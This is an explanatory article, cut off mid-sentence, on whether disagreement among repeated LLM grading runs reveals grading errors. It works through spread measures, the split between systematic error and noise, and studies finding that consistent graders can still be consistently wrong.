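# Using variance and deviation between repeated LLM scores to detect grading errors

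## Scoring one answer several times

Since about 2023, many automated grading systems have used large language models (LLMs), which can score essays, short answers and written reasoning from plain instructions, without first being trained on marked papers. But an LLM may give the same answer different scores, even with the same instructions. Many grading systems therefore score every answer several times and send the answer to a human if the scores disagree. This is useful only to the extent that disagreement tends to accompany wrong grades.

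An LLM grader works from a text prompt containing the exam question, the rubric (the list of things an answer must contain to earn marks), instructions for applying the rubric, and the student's answer. Chen and Wan (2024) print their full prompt in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to grade explanations that students in an introductory mechanics course had written in exams. Each rubric had three items, each worth 0 or 1. On a problem about two water slides, for example, students earned the first item by mentioning conservation of energy or the theorem relating work to kinetic energy. One version of the prompt instructed the model to reason step by step about each item before assigning the 0 or 1, and to finish with three digits in curly brackets, such as {1,0,1}. A short script extracted the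 digits. If it found none, it sent the same prompt again, which happened between 3 and 10 times per 100 answers. Every answer went to the model as a separate request, so earlier grades could not influence later ones.

One such independent scoring, with the same prompt and rubric each time, is a run.

### Why identical requests return different scores

An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

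$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the most likely token. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example with four candidate tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the most likely token has a probability of 0.637, so the software picks a different token more than a third of the time. That probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2. Chen and Wan graded at a temperature of 0.8.

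Each token the model draws affects the text that follows, because it joins the context from which the model computes the next token. Chen and Wan had the model write its reasoning before the grade so that the reasoning would influence the grade. Two runs can therefore diverge long before either reaches a grade. Suppose a student writes that "nothing gets lost on the way down". One run may begin by noting that the student implies conservation of energy, and another by noting that the student never names it. Each run is then likely to give a grade that fits its opening.

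Repeated scores from a shared server often differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. A September 2025 post, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order of the additions changes with the batch size, which depends on traffic. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight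 said "New York City". When the company used arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. These routines are slower, and in a separate test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding differences of this size can change which token the model picks only when the top two tokens have almost equal scores. In a grader's output, the near-tie may be between two synonyms in the reasoning, which is harmless, or between a 3 and a 4, which can change the grade.

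The service behind the grader can also change over time. Scale AI, a company that uses LLMs to judge other AI systems, found that results from identical evaluations of a student-assistant chatbot shifted by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. It attributes the shifts to batching and to providers' constant adjustments to their models. These figures describe overall results for a chatbot, so they can't be used to estimate how much an exam mark would change. Repeated scoring can miss such shifts because runs made within the same hour probably use the same version of the model. Disagreement among those runs can't show that the model changed between grading Monday's papers and Friday's. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, usually doesn't control server-side effects in a commercial service.

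### The procedure, and who uses it

Systems that use this variation run the grader $n$ times on each answer and combine the $n$ scores into one final score, either the mean or the most frequent score (called "self-consistency" in the literature). They then measure how much the scores disagree. Answers whose disagreement is above a chosen threshold go to a human, and the rest keep the machine's grade.

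Studies differ widely in how many times they score each answer. Chen and Wan used five runs, which they considered enough to detect variation while keeping GPT-4o's total running time under two hours. They took the most frequent set of three digits as the grade, and if two sets tied, they kept whichever came first in the data table. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, scored 46 students' answers to 130 open questions and coding exercises 20 times each. Their system, SURE, takes the majority score and replaces it with a human's when agreement among the runs is low. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared measures of disagreement across 14 models and 14 grading questions, and settled on five runs because more would be too expensive in practice.

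Some studies use repeated scoring for purposes other than flagging errors. Bhandari and Pardos (2025) graded each algebra answer ten times and took the most common result to reduce errors. The University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* of its exam pilots, in finance and political science, averaged three runs and used the variance between them to compare models. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system that flags suspicious cases without repeated scoring. The system grades each answer once, then a second LLM process compares groups of graded answers and queues suspicious cases, such as similar reasoning with different marks, for the instructor.

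The most obvious reason to score an answer several times is cost. Chen and Wan paid about five dollars per 100 answers for the whole process, including written feedback, and a human who reads only the flagged answers saves most of the hours that full marking would take. The Zurich paper measures consistency for the sake of fairness, because a student's mark should not depend on which run produced it.

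In Europe there is also a legal reason. The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, includes among these uses systems that grade tests, quizzes and exams contributing to a final evaluation, even if they only propose grades. A tool that looks for odd patterns in grades instructors have already given can escape the high-risk category. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and override the output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The duties will apply to grading systems from 2 December 2027; the original date was 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus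 on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary. Article 14 doesn't mention repeated scoring or thresholds, but a disagreement flag is one way to direct a reviewer's attention to possible anomalies. However, an answer without a flag may look as if someone has checked it, and so encourage automation bias.

### Measures of spread

Spread is any measure of how much the scores for one answer differ between runs. If five runs score an answer 3, 4, 5, 4 and 4 out of 10, the mean and the majority score are both 4. In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the score from run $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ runs, and $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave score $k$.

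| Measure | Formula | Value for 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | $s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$ | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | $s = \sqrt{s^2}$ | 0.71 |
| Range | $\max x_i - \min x_i$ | 2 |
| Share agreeing with the majority | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.6 |
| Normalised entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k \,/\, \log n$ | 0.59 |
| z-score of a single run | $(x_i - \bar{x})/s$ | 1.41 for the 5, −1.41 for the 3 |

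Some software divides the variance by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which here gives 0.4. A low share of scores agreeing with the majority is a warning sign, so Li and colleagues subtract this share from 1 to make higher values always mean less certainty. They also count the distinct scores (three here) and subtract the gap between the shares of the two most common scores from 1, which gives 1 − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.6.

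Entropy is zero when all runs give the same score and grows as the runs scatter over more scores. The shares 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.37 in base-2 logarithms. Chen and Wan divide by the logarithm of the number of runs, here $\log_2 5 = 2.32$, so that five different scores would give exactly 1. The result here is 0.59, which is above their threshold of 0.4, so their method would flag these five scores. Dividing instead by the logarithm of the number of possible scores, eleven on a scale from 0 to 10, would give 0.396, and the same scores would not be flagged.

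With five runs, normalised entropy can take only seven values. It is 0.31 when four runs agree and one differs, and 0.42 when three agree on one result and two on another. A threshold of 0.4 therefore flags an answer if at least two of the five runs differ from the most common result, and a threshold of 0.35 would flag the same answers.

Variance, standard deviation and range depend on how far apart the scores are, but entropy and the majority share do not. The runs 0, 4, 10, 4, 4 have the same entropy as 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, but their range is 10 and their variance 12.8. Li and colleagues object to using variance because grades are often ordered labels without equal distances between them. The step from "irrelevant" to "contradictory" need not equal the step from "partially correct" to "fully correct", so arithmetic on such labels has no clear meaning. The measured spread also depends on whether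 it is calculated from the rubric items or from the total. In Chen and Wan's scheme, {1,0,1} and {1,1,0} both total 2 points, so two runs that disagree about two of the three rubric items show no spread in the total.

A z-score expresses how many standard deviations a score lies from an expected value. Within a set of runs, the expected value is their mean, and no z-score among $n$ runs can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. The limit for five runs is 1.79, so a rule that flags any run more than two standard deviations from the mean would never flag one. Other systems take the expected value from outside the runs, for instance from a statistical prediction of the student's score. "Anomaly score" is the loosest of these terms and covers any number that rises as a score moves away from its expected value.

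### Errors and flags

Checking whether a flag was right requires a reference grade, which is a human grade to compare with the final score. A grading error is a final score that differs from the reference grade by more than a stated tolerance. A false flag is a flag on a correctly graded answer, and a missed error is a grading error without a flag. Studies choose the reference grade differently. For three of their five sources of answers, Li and colleagues used the label that two expert graders agreed on, with a third grader settling disputes. Chen and Wan kept two human graders' grades separate and counted a machine grade as potentially wrong only if it differed from both. This test is more lenient, so fewer grades count as errors.

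Suppose the tolerance is one point and the system flags any answer with a range above 1. Four cases are then possible:

| Runs | Final score | Reference grade | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | Stable and right | Correct grade, no flag |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 3 | Stable and wrong | Missed error |
| 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | Unstable and right | False flag |
| 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 7 | Unstable and wrong | Error sent to a human |

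The first two rows have identical runs, as do the last two, so only the human grade shows which scores are wrong. Raising the threshold to a range above 2 would remove the false flag but also miss the error in the last row. The stable but wrong answer goes unflagged at every threshold because its error is systematic, meaning that it repeats from run to run, and its spread is therefore zero. To judge a measure without choosing a threshold, researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grading error gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen correct grade. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

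## What spread can and cannot show about error

A grade that is wrong in the same way on every run escapes every threshold, and a little algebra shows why. Write the score from run $i$ as

$$x_i = r + b + e_i$$

Here $r$ is the reference grade, $b$ is the systematic error and $e_i$ is the sampling noise in run $i$. The systematic error is the gap between the reference grade and the model's average score over infinitely many runs, so the noise averages zero by definition. Its variance is $\sigma^2$.

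The error of a single run is $b + e_i$, and its square is $b^2 + 2be_i + e_i^2$. Over many runs the middle term averages zero and the last term averages $\sigma^2$, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

Using the mean of $n$ independent runs as the final score reduces the mean squared error to $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, because much of the noise cancels. Going from five runs to twenty cuts the noise term to a quarter but leaves the bias term $b^2$ unchanged.

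Spread depends only on how far the runs lie from each other. The distance of one run from the mean of the runs is

$$x_i - \bar{x} = (r + b + e_i) - (r + b + \bar{e}) = e_i - \bar{e}$$

Neither $r$ nor $b$ affects the spread, so variance, range and entropy would all stay the same if every score rose by three marks. The mean of the runs estimates $r + b$, but no number of runs can separate the two.

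Take two answers that both have a reference grade of 4:

| Runs | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Variance (dividing by $n$) | Mean squared error of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ranked by spread, the correct grade looks more suspect than the wrong one.

People who measure physical quantities have long had the same problem. The standard guide to it, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) from the international metrology committee JCGM, analyses an instrument whose readings all share an unknown offset and an unknown scale factor. The uncertainty of the average has three terms, and only the one for random variation shrinks as readings accumulate. Graders can have scale errors too. A model that pulls all its marks towards the middle scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low, and it may do both very consistently.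 When repetition cannot sample an offset, the guide recommends estimating its likely size from other knowledge. For a grader, the obvious source is a calibration set, a sample of answers that humans have also graded.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on which steps are repeated. If zeroing an instrument is part of the procedure, JCGM would have the operator rezero it before every reading, because otherwise the zeroing error is the same each time and doesn't appear in the variation. Much the same is true of an LLM grader's prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a judge at a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to paraphrase the scoring instruction while keeping the checklist and the answers fixed. Some of the error that had been systematic would then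 appear as variation between scores.

Switching between models does the same for errors peculiar to one model. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, scores from three judge models differed by 2–4 times as much as repeated scores from one judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of an average score when $K$ judges come from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$. The part due to judge bias is

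$$\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K} \cdot \frac{K_{\text{tot}} - K}{K_{\text{tot}} - 1}$$

where $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance of the judges' biases. The number of answers or repetitions does not appear in it, so only more judges can reduce it. It reaches zero when the whole panel is in use, but that is partly a matter of definition, since the formula measures each judge's bias relative to the panel's average. An error that all the judges share is still there.

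### Mean error and fluctuation in a real grader

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses the same split to study how grading errors affect a later decision. A model answers factual questions and states the probability that each answer is correct. Developers then compare several rules for adjusting these probabilities and keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A grader supplies the ones and zeros, so its mistakes can change which rule has the lowest score.

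For two rules $a$ and $b$, the grader shifts the comparison away from the one that human labels would give by exactly

$$-2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

In this formula, $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ are the probabilities that the two rules give to answer $i$, $s_i$ is the grader's score between 0 and 1, $Y_i$ is the human label and $w_i$ is a weight. Suppose an answer is correct, rule $a$ gives it 0.72, rule $b$ gives it 1.00, and the grader wrongly scores it 0. The contribution before weighting is $-2 \times (-0.28) \times (-1) = -0.56$. A negative contribution favours rule $a$, even though rule $a$ gave the correct answer a lower probability.

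An LLM grader may score the same answer differently from run to run, so the error $s_i - Y_i$ is the sum of its mean over runs and a particular run's deviation from that mean. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the standard deviation of the second part by $\sqrt{R}$, so four runs halve it, but averaging does not change the mean error. Feng and colleagues estimated the mean error from four runs per answer, which also required the human labels.

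The simplest grader in the study is exact match, a program that accepts an answer only if its wording matches an entry in a list of reference answers. It gives the same result every time, so its spread is always zero and rerunning it cannot reveal its errors. Of 141 answers in a pilot study, it accepted none of the 26 wrong ones but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. Because all these errors are rejections of correct answers, they favour whichever rule is less confident in the rejected answers. The rules chosen with exact-match labels appeared to be 0.239 Brier points better than the model's unadjusted probabilities, but were 0.103 points worse under human labels. With fresh questions they were only 0.017 points worse, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, though this has little effect on the 42% figure.

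In this study, the LLM judges' scores varied little between runs. For three judges that saw only the list of reference answers, two runs of the same judge on a later set of answers differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. The same judges scored correct answers an average of 0.16 to 0.20 below 1, about ten times the difference between runs, partly because the lists were incomplete. Among the answers used to develop the method, 26 were factually correct but marked incorrect in the dataset. Judges that had only the list gave these an average of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Every run reads the same incomplete list, so a judge's scores can agree with each other and still be too low. An exam rubric that omits a valid alternative method could produce the same kind of error.

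The form of the grader also affects the direction of its systematic errors. Feng and colleagues examined 48 combinations of rule pairs and answer groups, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. When the judge used a five-point scale, its systematic error went against the human preference in 29 combinations. When it only picked an error category, which a fixed table converted to a score, this happened in four. The groups overlap, so the counts are descriptive, and the judge graded short factual answers rather than exam scripts.

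### One yes/no criterion

Many rubrics, including Chen and Wan's, consist of yes/no criteria. Suppose the model gives the wrong verdict on one such criterion with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The variance of its verdicts is $p(1-p)$. Its systematic error has size $p$, because the average verdict differs from the correct one by $p$. The squared systematic error and the variance then add up to $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, which is the error rate.

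The variance is zero when the model is always right ($p = 0$) and zero again when it is always wrong ($p = 1$). It peaks at 0.25 when the verdict is a coin toss. With five runs:

| Chance of a wrong verdict in each run | Variance | All five runs agree | All five agree on the wrong verdict | Majority verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 17% | 0.2% | 16% |
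| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 17% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 59% | 59% | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that grades a criterion wrongly 90% of the time will usually show little spread across five runs. All five agree on the wrong verdict with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and four of the five are wrong in another 33% of cases. Chen and Wan's threshold takes two dissenting runs to trigger, so it would miss the error on this single criterion 92% of the time.

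More runs would make full agreement rarer. With twenty runs, a model that errs 90% of the time would agree on the wrong verdict in every run only 12% of the time. More runs would also make the variance estimate more accurate, but the true variance is 0.09 whether the model errs 10% or 90% of the time.

When a rubric has several criteria and the verdicts on them are independent, the variance of the total score is the sum of their variances. If a model grades three one-point criteria and is always wrong on the first, wrong half the time on the second and always right on the third, the total has a variance of 0.25, all of it from the second criterion. Flagging this answer may still lead a reviewer to find the error on the first criterion, but only because the reviewer rereads the whole answer.

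There is some evidence that repeated errors do not go away as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated question-answering errors that a model repeats across samples from those that vary. The varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while the repeated ones stayed as frequent or became more so. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on the repeated errors. A study of question answering cannot establish that grading follows the same pattern. If it does, a better grader would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would show no spread across repeated scores.

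### Why five runs measure spread poorly

So far the argument has treated $\sigma^2$ as known. In practice a grading system has to estimate it from a handful of runs. For normally distributed scores, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $n-1$ and variance $2(n-1)$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error of the sample variance:

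$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the sample variance is 100% at three runs, 71% at five, 47% at ten and 32% at twenty. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 runs. The relative standard error of the standard deviation is about half as large, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. JCGM puts it at 36% for five readings and 24% for ten.

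The variance of five repeated scores is an imprecise basis for deciding which answers go to a human marker. If the true variance is 1, the sample variance will fall between 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. If the model is equally noisy on two answers, there is about a one in ten chance that one sample variance will be more than six times the other. A ranking of answers by spread is therefore partly due to chance, which weakens the link between measured spread and error even where the true noise and the error are closely related.

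The range also grows with the number of runs, because each new run can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it. For normally distributed scores, the constants in Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* give an expected range of 1.69 standard deviations for three runs, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.60 points in LLM judges, which would give expected ranges of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 points. A threshold chosen with three runs will therefore flag more answers with ten, even if the grader is no noisier. Dividing the range by the constant for the number of runs removes most of this effect, at least when the scores are roughly normal.

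For z-scores within a set of runs the trouble is their ceiling, 1.79 for five runs. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, show where the ceiling comes from. An extreme score pulls the mean towards itself and also inflates the standard deviation. Let four runs equal $x$ and the fifth equal $x + 5y$, with $y$ positive. The mean is $x + y$, the standard deviation is $y\sqrt{5}$, and the z-score of the odd run is

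$$\frac{4y}{y\sqrt{5}} = 1.79$$

Because $y$ cancels, the last score has the same z-score in 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 as in 4, 4, 4, 4, 10. Using ten runs raises the maximum z-score to 2.85, so a score can exceed a cut-off of 2 but still not the common cut-off of 3.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, because a single extreme value hardly changes either. This works well for continuous measurements but fails on whole-number grades. Whenever three of five runs agree, as in 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, the median distance is zero, and the outlier formula divides by it.

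NIST, the US standards institute, describes another remedy, Grubbs' test. Its cut-off depends on the number of observations and is 1.72 for five observations at the usual 5% level. The test can therefore flag an outlier among five scores, but it flags both the lone 5 and the lone 10 because their z-scores are identical. The result also has little bearing on the final grade here, since the majority score is 4 in either case.

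### Coarse scales and the ends of the scale

Grades usually come in whole or half marks, and this rounding can change the spread even when the grader's noise stays the same. Phillips, Toman and Estler (2008), in *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements*, studied instruments that round a noisy reading to the nearest step. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 steps. If the true value is on a step, almost every reading shows that step, and all five of five readings agree 94% of the time. If it is midway between two steps, the readings split evenly, and all five agree only 6% of the time.

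An answer that falls between the rubric's descriptions of a 3 and a 4 may well be flagged, because small differences between runs can tip the score either way, even though both marks are defensible and lie within one point of the reference grade. An answer for which the model clearly favours a 3 will get a 3 every time, whether or not 3 is right. Identical readings do not imply certainty even for a good instrument. JCGM gives a balance that reads to the nearest gram a standard uncertainty of 0.29 g from its display alone, however often it repeats the same number. The comparison is loose, because an LLM does not compute an exact mark and round it.

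Repeated scores can vary less when their mean is near either end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, runs with mean $m$ cannot have a variance (dividing by $n$) above $m(10 - m)$. The largest possible standard deviation is therefore 5 at a mean of 5, 1.4 at a mean of 9.8, and 0 at a mean of 10. A generous grader that puts many scores near the top will show little spread on them, including on answers that deserved a 6.

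The limit also makes spread useful as a warning when an answer truly deserves 10. Noise can only push its scores down, so any spread puts the mean below 10. By the same inequality, the shortfall is at least a tenth of the variance. If five runs give such an answer 10, 10, 9, 10 and 8, the mean is 9.4 and the disagreement is a sign of a small but real underestimate, although the majority score is still 10.

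### When spread does predict error

Spread could still help flag the worst answers among many, since the decomposition above describes only one answer at a time. If answer $i$ has systematic error $b_i$ and noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, the mean squared error of its average score over $n$ runs is $b_i^2 + \sigma_i^2/n$. When $b_i^2$ is unrelated to $\sigma_i^2$ across answers, spread can predict only the second term, which is usually small. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and five runs, the noise term is 0.07, while a systematic error of one point contributes 1. Adding runs improves the estimate of spread but also shrinks the noise term.

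Spread is a good warning of error if answers with large $\sigma_i^2$ also tend to have large $b_i^2$. This is plausible because answers that are hard to grade could have both more noise and more systematic error. Repeated runs may give different scores to a vague phrase such as "nothing gets lost on the way down", and their average score is also more likely to differ from the teacher's than for a textbook sentence.

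Feng and colleagues' audit of four earlier graders partly fits this picture. The least repeatable outputs were "cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "partial", and most of the answers that received them were correct. Partial credit was therefore too low for most of the answers that the graders scored inconsistently. But a model can also misread a rubric item, or lack a fact it needs, and give the same wrong score every time. These errors have large $b_i^2$ and small $\sigma_i^2$, and if they are common they can cancel out the benefit.

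How much this matters is easy to see with two invented exams. Each has 1,000 yes/no criteria, and on 900 of them the model errs with probability 0.1 per run. In exam A it errs with probability 0.9 on the other 100, perhaps because the rubric is misleading. In exam B those 100 are ambiguous, and it errs with probability 0.5. The system takes the majority of five runs and flags every criterion on which the runs are not unanimous. On average:

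| | Exam A | Exam B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final verdicts | 107 | 58 |
| Flagged verdicts | 410 | 462 |
| Errors among the flagged | 48 | 55 |
| Missed errors | 59 | 3 |
| Error rate among the flagged | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Error rate among the unflagged | 10.0% | 0.6% |

The flags catch 95% of the errors in exam B but only 45% in exam A, where they catch 48 errors and a random selection of 410 verdicts would have caught about 44. The error rate among flagged verdicts is nearly the same in both exams, so checking only those verdicts would not reveal this difference. A trial of a flagging system therefore has to check a sample of unflagged verdicts as well.

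Weather forecasters have studied a similar question for decades. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the resulting ensemble to judge how reliable the forecast is. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) argue in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that spread and accuracy need not correlate strongly even in a perfect ensemble, one that samples every source of forecast error correctly. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* explains that this is because spread estimates the expected size of the error, not the error in an individual case, so a forecast with a wide spread can still turn out right by luck.

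The correlation between spread and the size of the error also depends on how much the spread varies from case to case. If errors are normally distributed and the true spread is known, the correlation is about 0.31 when the spread typically varies by a quarter of its mean, and 0.51 when it varies by half its mean. Under these assumptions, it can't exceed 0.80. Whitaker and Loughe therefore expect spread to be most useful where it changes a lot from day to day, and when it is unusually large or small. In grading, this would favour exams that mix very clear answers with very ambiguous ones, and flagging only the most extreme cases.

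In a perfect weather ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so the spread matches the typical forecast error by construction. A teacher's grade is not another run of the LLM grader, so sampling doesn't guarantee that the runs differ from each other as much as they differ from the teacher. The spread could vary widely from answer to answer and still be unrelated to the grader's errors. Testing whether hard answers raise both spread and error requires human grades, and the result may differ between exams, as may the best threshold.

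## Do repeatable graders score correctly?

Researchers have tested this by running graders several times on the same answers and comparing the scores with human marks. Most of these experiments compare graders with each other, to see whether a model that repeats its own scores also scores correctly. Using spread to flag errors depends on whether a single model's scores vary on the answers it grades wrongly, and in some trials they did. The comparison between graders still matters for flagging, because if a model repeats nearly all its scores, spread can flag very few answers, however many of those scores are wrong.

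### How much scores vary between runs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports some of the noisiest scores. It used 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, ethics and mathematics. Each task had two answers written by OpenAI models, one of them by GPT-4o-mini. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1. Differences between runs on the same task made up 44.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between tasks made up the rest.

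That percentage depends as much on the answers as on the graders. The study deliberately used strong answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little difference in quality to detect. The variance between runs was 0.359, which implies a variance between questions of about 0.44. In an exam whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would make up only 0.359/(0.359 + 4), or 8%, of the total variance. The noise might be larger in such an exam, though, because the study's scores were near 10 and had little room to vary.

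The two models also compared the answers to each task 50 times, choosing the better one each time. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices went against its own majority. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. It took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with the model's own majority, because the study had no human grades for the 29 tasks. The study counts minority choices as "incorrect outcomes", but wherever the majority is wrong, some of the minority choices are right. More runs would also not resolve every disagreement. The two models' majorities differed on 7 of the 29 tasks, and rewording the prompt changed a model's majority in 5 of 20 cases.

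### Stable judges with large errors

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on pairs of answers for which the better answer was known or human experts had stated a preference. Sixteen of the models judged each pair three to five times, with the answers in both orders. The models ran at temperature zero with built-in reasoning switched off. Test–retest reliability, a model's agreement with itself across runs (1 is perfect), averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged by human experts, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

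Yet many of these repeatable verdicts depended on which answer came first. In the median model, swapping the order changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench it was 38%. Three of the models show how loosely repeatability and accuracy were connected:

| Model | Test–retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct labels (JudgeBench) |
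|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Every pair appears in both orders, and position bias is how far the share of verdicts favouring the first answer is from one half. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 models but had the third-lowest kappa of all 21 on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable and had the second-highest kappa.

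Norman and colleagues predicted that at least one model would combine reliability above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10, and two did. This shows that the combination can occur, but not that it is typical. The models were choosing between two answers, whose order could influence the result. A grader marking one answer against a rubric has no order of answers to react to, but it could still be consistently influenced by something else that should not matter, such as the order of the rubric items.

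*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used a task closer to grading. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions, and nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. Two locally run models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored every response three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
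| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus average human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more repeatable model was further from the human scores. The human graders agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.967), so their disagreements explain little of the gap. LLaMA-3-8B did worst on mathematics, where its scores had almost no correlation with the human graders' scores (0.03) and differed from theirs by an average of 36 points.

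The first row of the table is the most troublesome for a flagging system. LLaMA-3-8B's repeated scores differed on only about 8 of the 300 responses. Even a rule that flags any spread at all would send only those 8 to a human, although the average error is nearly 28 points. The same rule would flag about 23 responses with Qwen2.5-7B.

Two models are too few to establish a general relation between repeatability and accuracy. The uncertainty intervals for their correlations with the human scores overlap widely, though the intervals for their average errors do not. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-2's responses may not resemble students' answers.

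### Averaging the runs of essay graders

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve models as essay graders and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses. Each model scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, a Brazilian national secondary-school exam, three times at a temperature of 0.7. ENEM marks run from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters marked every essay.

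The models differed greatly in severity, meaning how harshly they marked on average. Llama 3.3 70B marked the ENEM essays 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower. All twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but these don't measure severity because a correlation stays the same when every mark falls by the same amount.

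The human ENEM marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay, so their accuracy is uncertain. But the 219-point difference between the models does not depend on the human marks. ASAP has better human marks. Its two trained raters' averages differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models were 15–33% apart. Eleven models will tend to have a wider range than two raters, but even the standard deviation of the models' severity was 8–15 times that of the raters.

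Since every model scored every ENEM essay three times, Sunkavalli could divide the variance of the scores by source:
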